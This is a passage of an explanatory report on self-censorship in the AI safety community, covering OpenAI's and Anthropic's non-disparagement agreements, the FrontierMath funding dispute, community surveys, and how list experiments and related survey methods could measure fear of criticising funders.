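Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign an agreement that would have limited his freedom to criticise the company. In a LessWrong thread, he estimated that the equity he had given up was worth at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, although he did not yet know what he would say and was a little afraid of media attention. He was also still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

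Readers offered the kind of support RobertM had wanted for critics in 2023. One proposed that AI safety funders reward Kokotajlo, and Oliver Habryka considered raising money to replace some of what he had lost. Another reader thought it might be better to pay for a lawsuit, since a court ruling would help every former employee. But Kokotajlo had decided before anyone offered to help, and most people would find it hard to give up that much money on the chance that strangers might replace it.

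Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his statement that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo reported that, according to papers leaked to Vox, Altman and other senior executives had signed documents containing the threat. This casts doubt on his claim that he had not known.

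If Altman was right that nobody had lost vested equity, someone searching for a case of retaliation in April 2024 would have found none, even if the agreement had kept hundreds of people quiet. Similarly, some participants in the burner-account thread could not find a critic whom a funder had punished, but a threat that silences critics leaves none to punish. Most grantees, however, face no written threat.

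### What people said once they were free

On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it released most of them from the ban on criticism. The company also promised to remove the ban from its standard exit papers, but it kept agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other.

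If the ban had been holding back a great deal of criticism, we would expect some of it to appear after the release, but little did at first. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post on who was still bound, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Only seven people had publicly reported that the ban did not bind them, and some of those, such as Kokotajlo, had never signed.

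Some of the others worked in AI policy or on evaluating models, where readers might take their silence about OpenAI for approval. One reader was surprised that they had not clarified their position, but another thought it normal for most people to say nothing in public. Some may not have noticed the clause when they signed, in which case it could not have frightened them.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees published an open letter about AI companies. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accompanying allegations thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. According to the letter, confidentiality agreements kept its signatories from saying more. That may be true, but the lack of detail is also consistent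 with their not having hidden much.

Stronger criticism came in April 2025, when twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Fortune (2025), one of them, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of OpenAI's practices. Under the old terms, a former employee who wrote that could have lost his equity. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, so he had other reasons to criticize OpenAI as well as more freedom to do so.

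### Anthropic's agreements

In the summer of 2024, Habryka wrote on LessWrong that he knew from private information that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had never tied such promises to vested equity. He said it had included them by default in severance agreements, which offer departing staff extra money, and in some employment contracts outside the United States.

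McCandlish said that this routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. He promised that Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point".

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who left Anthropic in mid-2022, said that his own agreement clearly forbade him to discuss its existence or terms. He had signed it for a cash payment, had no equity to lose, and thought in hindsight that he had undervalued his freedom to speak. Anthropic released him from the agreement when he asked. McCandlish then said that Anthropic was not denying that it had offered secret agreements.

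Nanda did not think the company had behaved especially badly, and there are good reasons to consider the case milder than OpenAI's. A start-up founder pointed out that the severance templates he had received from a leading law firm and an investor both banned disparagement and required secrecy. Employees who refused to sign such a letter usually gave up a few weeks' or months' extra pay, not shares they had already earned. But people who have no plans to criticise anybody may agree to a long silence even for a small payment.

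The way the information came out supports the view that the forums are open. Habryka accused Anthropic under his own name, one of its founders answered him on the same site, and a former employee publicly contradicted the founder. But Nanda's agreement had existed for about two years by then, and a reader who counted critical posts about Anthropic during that time would not have known that some of its former staff had promised not to write any.

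### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI created to test AI systems. Epoch published the first version of its paper in November 2024 without naming a funder. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. The same day, Epoch issued a revised version of the paper, in which it thanked OpenAI for its support.

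In January 2025, a LessWrong user complained that Epoch had kept OpenAI's funding of its math benchmark from the public and from many of the people who wrote the problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the post said that more than 60 mathematicians had not known of OpenAI's role. By 21 January, Meyer (2025) had covered the dispute in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* for Fortune's newsletter.

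The funding mattered because OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions. The company had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them. Several commenters thought OpenAI could improve its models without training on the answers, by testing many experimental versions on the problems. Some mathematicians had probably contributed believing that no AI company would have that advantage.

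Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, wrote in the LessWrong comments that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing where the money came from and what OpenAI could see. Epoch had told some mathematicians, though not consistently, that an AI company was paying, but had not named the company. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

Epoch AI's formal statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, is more exact. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. Epoch asked before announcing the benchmark in November but received permission only before the o3 announcement. But the contract had never prevented Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring their work.

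The contract explains why the public did not know, but only partly explains why the mathematicians did not. Carelessness is the simplest explanation for the rest. Epoch may also have worried that some mathematicians would refuse to take part, but no one has produced evidence for this. Either way, Epoch was withholding a fact about its business rather than an opinion it was afraid to express.

Money influenced the silence, since Epoch had approached several possible funders before it agreed terms with OpenAI. An organisation with plenty of other offers could more easily have insisted on telling everyone. Epoch has since promised to disclose sponsorship and data access from the start, and Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists its supporters and what they gave. Open Philanthropy, the main AI safety funder, still gave it $8.5 million in April 2025, three months after the dispute.

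### Which silences count as fear

The earlier test, whether someone would have published a harmless post that nobody could trace, gives different answers for the people in these cases.

| Who kept quiet | Likely reason | Would an untraceable post have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| An early Alameda employee | Fear for a career in the movement | Probably |
| Leaders who heard the warnings | Trust, doubt or an interest in the money | Not if they disbelieved the warnings |
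| Former OpenAI staff who had criticisms | A contract that put their equity at risk | For some of them |
| Former Anthropic staff who had criticisms | A promise made for severance pay | Only for those willing to break it |
| Epoch AI, about its funder | A contract | Only for staff willing to break it |
| Many FrontierMath contributors | They did not know who was paying | No |

Anyone who withheld a criticism of OpenAI to keep her shares is a counterexample to the literal claim that nobody in the field holds back for fear of losing money. But people who make this claim about the forums usually mean that nobody holds back for fear of unwritten penalties, such as a funder quietly passing over a critic. A contract that binds a known group of people is weak evidence of how a grantee who has signed nothing similar behaves.

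Of these cases, the early Alameda employee's is therefore the best example of the disputed kind of silence. Even so, it concerns a powerful donor's standing in the movement and the jobs it controlled, not the renewal of a particular AI safety grant.

Silence under confidentiality agreements is harder to classify because people often say less than the agreements allow. Buck Shlegeris thought it was reasonable to sign agreements that protect specific information, and had signed at least three with OpenAI. Habryka replied that people who were unsure what such an agreement covered tended to say almost nothing about the organisation. A former employee who could lawfully criticise a company's strategy but stays silent in case its lawyers disagree is censoring herself out of fear, even though a contract gave rise to that fear.

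### Suspicions that did not hold up

After OpenAI's agreements became public, some people were wrongly suspected of staying silent because they had signed similar ones.

Bankman-Fried does not appear to have bought his former colleagues' silence. An employee who quit Alameda in early 2018 later wrote that his severance agreement had no ban on disparagement, and a commenter said that none of the people who left had one, so the former staff could legally have spoken. Bankman-Fried had also let the employee tell job candidates why they should not join. Another former colleague told TIME that Bankman-Fried's attitude was "I could destroy you". Both accounts could be true, since he may have treated people differently.

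Not all of OpenAI's former safety and policy staff had signed its non-disparagement agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger as not bound by it, either because they had refused to sign or because OpenAI had never asked them to. Anthropic did not offer such an agreement to everyone who left either, since a man who left in mid-2023 said that the company had not offered him one.

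According to The Decoder, the confidentiality agreements that FrontierMath contributors signed only required them to keep the problems secret. A contributor who knew about OpenAI's funding could have discussed it.

All these suspicions were about contracts, which people can check by reading them or asking those who signed. It is harder to check whether a grantee deleted a paragraph because she was afraid. So the fact that fewer reports of fear have turned out to be wrong doesn't show that they are more reliable than reports of gagging agreements.

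### Why these cases give no rate

We know about these silences because they ended, so they cannot tell us how common silence is. The relationship is

silences that come to light = all silences × share that come to light

If half of all important silences come to light, three known cases suggest about six in total. If only one in a hundred does, they suggest about 300. We don't know which figure is closer to the truth.

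The cases that come to light are also unlikely to be typical. Someone can leak a contract, but a researcher who decides not to write a post may leave no trace. If a field had 20 silences imposed by contract and 100 caused by fear, and half of the first group but only two of the second came to light, the public would hear of ten contractual cases and two caused by fear, even though fear was five times as common a cause. With different numbers, silence caused by fear could be as rare as the public cases suggest.

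Reporters and courts also investigated FTX and OpenAI because billions of dollars were involved. Few people would spend months finding out what the staff of a small training programme had thought of its main funder. But a list of silences also leaves out every time somebody posted a warning early and the organisation fixed the problem. Those cases rarely become scandals, and they would support the view that criticism is open.

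How long a silence takes to come to light also varies widely. The public learned about the dispute at Alameda after roughly four and a half years and about Nanda's agreement after two, but FrontierMath's contributors learned about OpenAI's role within about ten weeks of the benchmark's announcement. If the longer delays are typical, most of what people in AI safety kept quiet about in 2025 and 2026 has yet to come out, so those years look more open now than they will later.

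## What surveys of self-censorship find

Forum posts and secret votes do not record the criticism people keep to themselves, so researchers who study self-silencing in online communities survey the members. They pick topics likely to divide a community and ask members whether they would feel able to discuss them. Nobody appears to have published such a survey about AI safety workers and their funders. The closest substitutes are two informal forms and some larger surveys with other purposes.

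### What people in the community have told each other

*This is why people are reluctant to write on the EA Forum* (Pinsent, 2024) reports the results of an anonymous form that asked people why they were reluctant to write there and what would make it easier. Twenty people replied in four days. Some said they were too busy, and others said a post took too long to write. One said that if karma did not affect members' voting power, there would be less groupthink and they would write "often and happily, instead of seldom and begrudgingly". Another wanted discussions to be less tied to people's identities. The form did not ask whether people were reluctant, so the replies can suggest reasons for silence but not how many people are silent.

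An AI safety researcher has given equally ordinary reasons against commenting on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The researcher did not share the audience's assumptions, and in one discussion private messages had helped the two sides understand each other about five times faster than long public comments would have.

Grilo (2024) came closer to asking about fear in *How much pressure do you feel against externally expressing views*. A researcher had said that managers at Rethink Priorities told him off for an email to Open Philanthropy, in which he wrote that effective altruists shouldn't fund many people to study wild animal welfare. To find out how common such experiences were, Grilo used a form to ask people how much pressure they felt against publicly expressing views that differed from those of their manager or organisation. Twelve people answered, including Grilo.

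| Pressure felt | Answers | Who gave them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Someone at 80,000 Hours; someone who gave no details |
| Mild | 2 | Grilo; a research director at Charity Entrepreneurship |
| Moderate | 2 | A product manager at a software company; a research associate in public service |
| Significant | 1 | Someone who gave only a name |
| Extreme | 5 | A British civil servant; a lawyer; a call-centre worker; two people who gave no details |

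Five respondents (42 per cent) felt extreme pressure, but three of them worked outside effective altruism. The three people who named an employer within the movement felt mild pressure or none. This is only slightly reassuring, because anyone working there who felt extreme pressure had a good reason not to name their employer, and two people left the name blank.

The wording of the question also caused problems. One commenter felt entirely free to disagree with his employer in a personal capacity but not while doing his job, and the question didn't separate the two. The lawyer chose "extreme" because the employer would dislike any public comment on relevant legal issues, favourable or not.

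Grilo's own experience is more informative than his statistics. He was a contractor for ALLFED, a charity that works on feeding people after global disasters, and had posted several pieces questioning how bad the famine after a nuclear war would be. He sensed that ALLFED would have preferred him not to post them, but he had no trouble renewing his contract. His experience would reassure other critics who depend on the organizations they criticize, though it comes from only one charity. Grilo guessed that a typical Forum user with the same views about nuclear winter would not have posted any of these pieces.

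The larger surveys mostly measured satisfaction. *Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) analyses answers that 398 people gave Rethink Priorities in December 2023 and January 2024. Most trusted Open Philanthropy, though trust was slightly lower than a year earlier. Of the 304 who explained what dissatisfied them about the movement, 20 per cent called its leadership a very important reason, and some complained of groupthink, deference or concentrated funding. None of the published results concerns criticism that people withheld.

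Thirty-one per cent had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, probably in many cases because FTX had damaged the name. They did this to manage what outsiders thought of them, so it is weak evidence of how freely they spoke to one another.

The EA Forum team received 609 valid responses to a survey in August 2023. *Data from the 2023 EA Forum user survey* (Cheng, 2024) reports how useful people found the site and whether it had affected their careers, but has no results on fear. People who had posted or commented were heavily over-represented, which is a serious problem for studying those who stay silent. The team gave posters' and commenters' answers less weight to compensate, but weighting cannot recover the opinions of people who didn't take the survey.

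Two of the findings bear on how posting under one's own name might affect a career. One respondent said the most useful thing about the Forum was reading people's posting histories, "especially when evaluating them for grants", so grantees who suspect that evaluators read their old posts are right in at least one case. But 6.8 per cent of people who had posted got a job offer because of the Forum in the previous year, compared with 2.6 per cent of people who had neither posted nor commented. People looking for work may post more, but posting could help a career as well as harm it.

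### What people believe others think

Kuran's theory implies that a group whose members hide their opinions will misjudge what its members think. In 2024, a for-profit company tested for this misjudgment among roughly 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers. It asked them what they thought, and then what they expected their community as a whole to think.

The effective altruists overestimated one another's enthusiasm for the movement's more speculative causes. On a five-point scale, they rated existential risks such as AI at 3.84 on average but expected others to average 4.43. About a quarter of respondents agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, but respondents expected more than 40 per cent to agree. Someone who doubts longtermism and thinks most people disagree with her has more reason to keep quiet. This would fit Michael Plant's report of doubters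 who thought it unwise to speak.

But people can misjudge a community even when nobody in it hides their views. The predictions matched the easily visible way funders divided their money, so respondents may have mistaken the funders' priorities for everyone's. In a similar survey, researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed in the value of benchmarks and in solving practical problems by building larger models.

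The alignment researchers' answers are the best reason not to treat errors about colleagues' views as a measure of fear. Most of the researchers did not expect human-level AI within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They were accurate about which research directions their colleagues considered promising. Timelines are a safe subject to discuss in AI safety, so fear is unlikely to explain the mistake about them.

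The company recruited almost everyone through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so anyone who avoided both sites was unlikely to take part. Eighteen per cent of the alignment sample said they led or helped to lead an organisation, though a commenter suspected that many of these organisations were small and informal. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* also addressed mistaken impressions. It described people as having very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood, and set out a plan to compare readers' answers with those of 15 researchers.

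### Public argument alongside private silence

Surveys outside AI safety have found that many people report holding back their views even where open argument is common. The political scientists James Gibson and Joseph Sutherland tracked answers to a question, first put to Americans in 1954, about whether people feel as free to speak their minds as they used to. In 1954, at the height of the campaign against suspected communists, about 13 per cent said they felt less free, and by 2019 about 40 per cent did. Americans were still openly criticising their government and each other a great deal in 2019, so the amount of political argument would not have revealed how many people felt less free to speak.

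The question is a poor measure of how much people hold back, because someone who has never felt free to speak could truthfully say that nothing has changed. Gibson and Sutherland also found that people's view of the government had little to do with their answers. Worry about losing friends or trouble with family and neighbours seemed to matter more. Similarly, according to an editorial in The Harvard Crimson, Harvard students who were uncomfortable giving their opinions in 2024 mainly feared criticism from other students, not punishment by the university.

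If AI safety resembles these places, a survey with questions only about funders would miss much of the self-censorship. It would also be a mistake to ask people whether they "feel free to speak" and attribute every "no" to the concentration of funding.

The psychologist Cory Clark and colleagues studied a group much closer to AI safety researchers. In 2021 they surveyed 470 psychology professors in the United States about ten conclusions that are taboo in the discipline. For every conclusion, some professors were completely certain that it was true and others were completely certain that it was false. Those more confident that the taboo conclusions were true reported more self-censorship, so anyone relying on what professors said openly could have underestimated support for those conclusions.

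Tenured professors reported as much self-censorship as untenured ones, and as much fear of the consequences, including being fired, even though tenure makes a professor very hard to dismiss. Perhaps they cared more about their colleagues' opinion than about their salaries, or did not trust tenure to protect them. Tenured professors also differ from untenured ones in age and career, so the comparison does not show how tenure would affect a particular person.

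This finding makes comparisons between dependent and independent critics harder to interpret. Even if both groups criticised funders equally often, both could still be holding back, because a researcher with a secure income may fear social awkwardness as much as a grantee fears a rejected application.

### How a list experiment works

All these surveys have the same weakness. Someone too frightened to publish an opinion may also be too frightened to give it to a surveyor. In a list experiment, respondents can reveal a sensitive opinion to the researcher as a group while each of them keeps it private. For AI safety, it could go like this:

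- The researcher divides grantees into two groups at random.
- People in one group see three harmless statements, such as "I enjoy speaking to large audiences". They report how many of the three apply to them, but not which.
- People in the other group see the same three statements and a sensitive one: "In the past year, I decided not to publish a criticism of a funder because I feared the consequences."
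- They too report only a number.
- The researcher subtracts the first group's average from the second's.

If the averages are 1.40 and 1.62, the sensitive statement applies to about 22 per cent of the grantees. Someone who answers "two" doesn't reveal whether the sensitive statement is one of the two. But someone to whom all four statements apply has to answer "four", which reveals that the sensitive one applies. Careful researchers therefore choose harmless statements that seldom all apply to the same person.

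In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick used this method in two online surveys in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 respondents. They asked people directly about the government and the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), then asked the same questions in list form.

| Statement | Agreed when asked directly | Estimate from lists |
|---|---|---|
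| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | About 95% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people and responds to their needs | 90–94% | About 65% |
| No system of government I can think of is better than China's | 85–89% | Just over 50% |
| I would not protest because I fear the consequences | 8% | Nearly 40% |

The last comparison is the most useful one for AI safety because it separates fear from agreement. When asked directly in June, 64 per cent of respondents said they would not protest, and almost all of them explained that they supported the government's policies. Eight per cent of that group, or about 5 per cent of all respondents, admitted fear, while the lists indicated that nearly 40 per cent of all respondents were afraid. Similarly, a funder who asked its grantees directly might hear that nearly all of them kept quiet because they had no complaints.

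Chinese citizens could see plenty of harsh posts about officials online and still be unwilling to tell a stranger what they thought of the government.

Carter and colleagues believe that even the lists overstate support for the party, because respondents may have worried about being monitored online. They point out that support fell as the statements became less directly about the leadership. That is some evidence for their view, but people may simply like Xi more than they like the system.

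An earlier set of list experiments in China found no concealment. Carter and colleagues criticise that survey for using harmless statements that other people could check, such as attending a sports match every week. Interviewers in face-to-face surveys have also seen respondents count the items on their fingers, which would show the interviewer which ones applied. A badly designed list can therefore fail to detect concealment even when people are afraid to answer honestly.

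List experiments are designed to detect opinions that people are afraid to state openly, but they sometimes find little concealment. Carter and colleagues report that in Russia, Timothy Frye and colleagues measured 87 per cent support for Vladimir Putin with direct questions and roughly 80 per cent with lists. The gap of 7 percentage points compares with an average of 28.5 in the Chinese surveys, and Frye and colleagues concluded that Putin's ratings largely reflected what Russians thought. Even someone who is sure that AI safety grantees are hiding their opinions could run such a survey and find little concealment.

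### Reading the blank answers

Another clue is how often people decline to answer. Shen and Truex (2020), in *In Search of Self-Censorship*, calculated an index from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll:

index = share of "don't know" and blank answers on sensitive questions − the same share on harmless questions

The sensitive questions concerned confidence in the government, democracy and human rights. The harmless ones concerned trust in other people, satisfaction with life and confidence in television. Subtracting the share for the harmless questions adjusts for people who often say "don't know" because they have no opinion or find surveys difficult.

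The average was 0.022 in authoritarian countries and 0.014 in full democracies, a difference of less than one answer in a hundred. A few countries accounted for most of the difference. China had some of the highest values, but people in most authoritarian countries skipped political questions about as often as people in democracies. Shen and Truex took this as reason to doubt that citizens under authoritarian rule commonly fake their support. They acknowledged that the harshest governments do not allow such surveys.

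Shamaileh, in *On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates*, objects that severe fear can make people answer more questions. A "don't know" about the government may look like mild criticism, so a frightened person praises the government instead. He models each answer as a compromise between the person's real opinion and the one the government wants:

answer = (d × government's preferred answer + c × real opinion) ÷ (d + c)

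Here d is the expected harm from dissent and c is how much the person dislikes lying. Answers run from 1, no confidence in the government, to 5, a great deal of confidence, and "don't know" is 3. A firm critic might have a real opinion of 1 and a c of 0.5. If d is 0.05, the formula gives 1.4, which rounds to 1, so she gives her real opinion. If d is 0.5, it gives 3, and she says "don't know". If d is 1, it gives 3.7, which rounds to 4, so she claims quite a lot of confidence. The index would rise and then fall as the country became more repressive.

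The objection is weaker for AI safety. Shamaileh accepts that blank answers could measure concealment where people expect punishment only for active dissent. A grantee has little reason to think a foundation would hold a skipped question against her, so she can skip it instead of inventing praise. If grantees left blank 15 per cent of questions about their main funder but only 3 per cent of questions about a funder they had never dealt with, lack of knowledge would be an unlikely explanation, though some might have skipped questions about their main funder out of loyalty.

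### When a direct question is more accurate

List experiments are harder to answer than ordinary questions, and bored or confused people give careless numbers. Researchers who use these experiments long underestimated this problem. To check how much it matters, Kuhn and Vivyan, in *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, asked people in New Zealand and London whether they had failed to vote in their 2017 general elections. Official records showed who had voted.

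Some non-voters lied when asked directly, as expected. But the lists did not get more non-voters to admit to not voting, and they wrongly counted more voters as non-voters. Overall, the lists were significantly less accurate than the direct questions. They had looked more accurate by the usual checks because they gave a higher estimate of non-voting, and researchers tend to assume that a higher estimate of something embarrassing is closer to the truth.

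Suppose careless people pick a number at random. With three statements they choose from 0 to 3 and average 1.5, and with four they choose from 0 to 4 and average 2. The difference is 0.5, so the sensitive statement seems to apply to half of them, whatever the truth. The expected result is

list estimate = (1 − careless share) × true share + careless share × 0.5

If 10 per cent of grantees answered carelessly and none had ever withheld a criticism, the list would still produce an estimate that 5 per cent had. Other researchers have found such errors by adding a statement they knew applied to nobody.

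Direct questions, by contrast, underestimate self-censorship, because some people deny having censored themselves. The next table is based on the assumptions that half the people who had withheld a criticism out of fear would deny it when asked directly, and that 10 per cent of people answer a list question at random.

| True share | Direct question | List |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 23% |
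| 40% | 20% | 41% |

List experiments give more accurate estimates when self-censorship is common and people are reluctant to admit it, while direct questions are more accurate when it is rare. Kuhn and Vivyan reach the same general conclusion. In China, people had strong reasons to lie about a widespread opinion, so list experiments were probably worth using there. AI safety researchers may be more careful with numbers than the average respondent, but the London and New Zealand samples were also fairly well educated.

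### A survey for AI safety

A list experiment also needs a lot of people, because the harmless statements add noise. The number required in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ share²

SD is the standard deviation of the counts, a measure of how much they vary. Using 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and using 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. With an SD of 1 and a true share of 20 per cent, each group needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2², or about 390 people, which makes about 780 in all.

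Stephen McAleese estimated in September 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, including about 600 on technical research. The field has probably grown since then, but 780 people would have been 71 per cent of that total. The company that surveyed the field in 2024 got responses from about 125 alignment researchers, even though it donated $40 to a good cause for each eligible response. A list experiment with those 125 would have had a margin of error of about 35 percentage points either way, compared with about 7 for a direct question to which 20 per cent said yes.

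Even if all 1,100 had taken part, the list could have reliably detected a share only if it was about 17 per cent or higher. Detecting a share of 10 per cent would take about 3,100 people. A list experiment could therefore support the claim that fear is widespread but could not establish that it is rare.

The researcher can use fewer people by giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive statement in the first list for half of them and in the second for the rest. Each half then serves as the comparison group for the other, and about 390 people in total are enough if each person's two counts are unrelated. She can also choose harmless statements that make the counts vary less. A standard deviation of 0.7 would halve the number of people needed, but it would also make individual answers easier to guess.

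In another method, each person is asked whether they have withheld a criticism and flips a coin in private. They answer "yes" if it lands heads and tell the truth if it lands tails. If nobody has withheld a criticism, about half will answer "yes", but if 20 per cent have, about 60 per cent will. A survey of roughly 190 people could detect the difference. But people whose coin lands heads may not like answering "yes" to something they haven't done, and Shen and Truex note that indirect methods like this have run into problems in practice.

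The most practical survey would rely mainly on direct questions and use an indirect method as a check. It should ask about particular acts, since "Do you feel free to criticise funders?" invites people to report a mood. For instance: "In the past 12 months, did you decide not to publish a criticism of the organisation that provides most of your funding?" Anyone who said yes would then choose a main reason:

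- I didn't have time.
- I told the organisation privately.
- I wasn't sure I was right.
- I didn't want to hurt somebody.
- I feared losing money or a job.
- I feared what other people would think of me.
- Something else.

The researcher should ask each person the same questions about a funder they do not depend on, an AI company and a rival line of research. Someone who published her criticisms of those three but withheld criticism of her own funder for fear of losing money is describing a chilling effect. The survey needs a separate answer for people who had no criticism, or the researcher will mistake agreement for openness. The researcher could also ask how many critical posts each person published, to compare what the same people published and withheld over the same year.

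Recruiting survey respondents through the forums would be a mistake. In the Rethink Priorities survey, people who came through an email invitation were more satisfied with the movement than those who came from elsewhere, mostly the Forum. It would be better to draw a random sample from staff lists and public grant records, then remind people who don't reply. The sample should include people who have left the field, as some may have left after a dispute. If only 30 per cent reply, the researcher can't tell whether frightened people were more likely to answer, because they had something to report, or less likely, because they didn't trust the researcher.

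Respondents' trust would be hard to earn in such a small field, because an answer that combines an employer, a job title and a year of arrival could identify one person. The researcher should therefore collect broad categories and publish no results for groups of fewer than ten. Coefficient Giving should not run the survey, and an organisation that hopes for its money would also be a poor choice. A university team funded by someone else would be better, provided people inside the field helped it decide which questions are risky to dispute.
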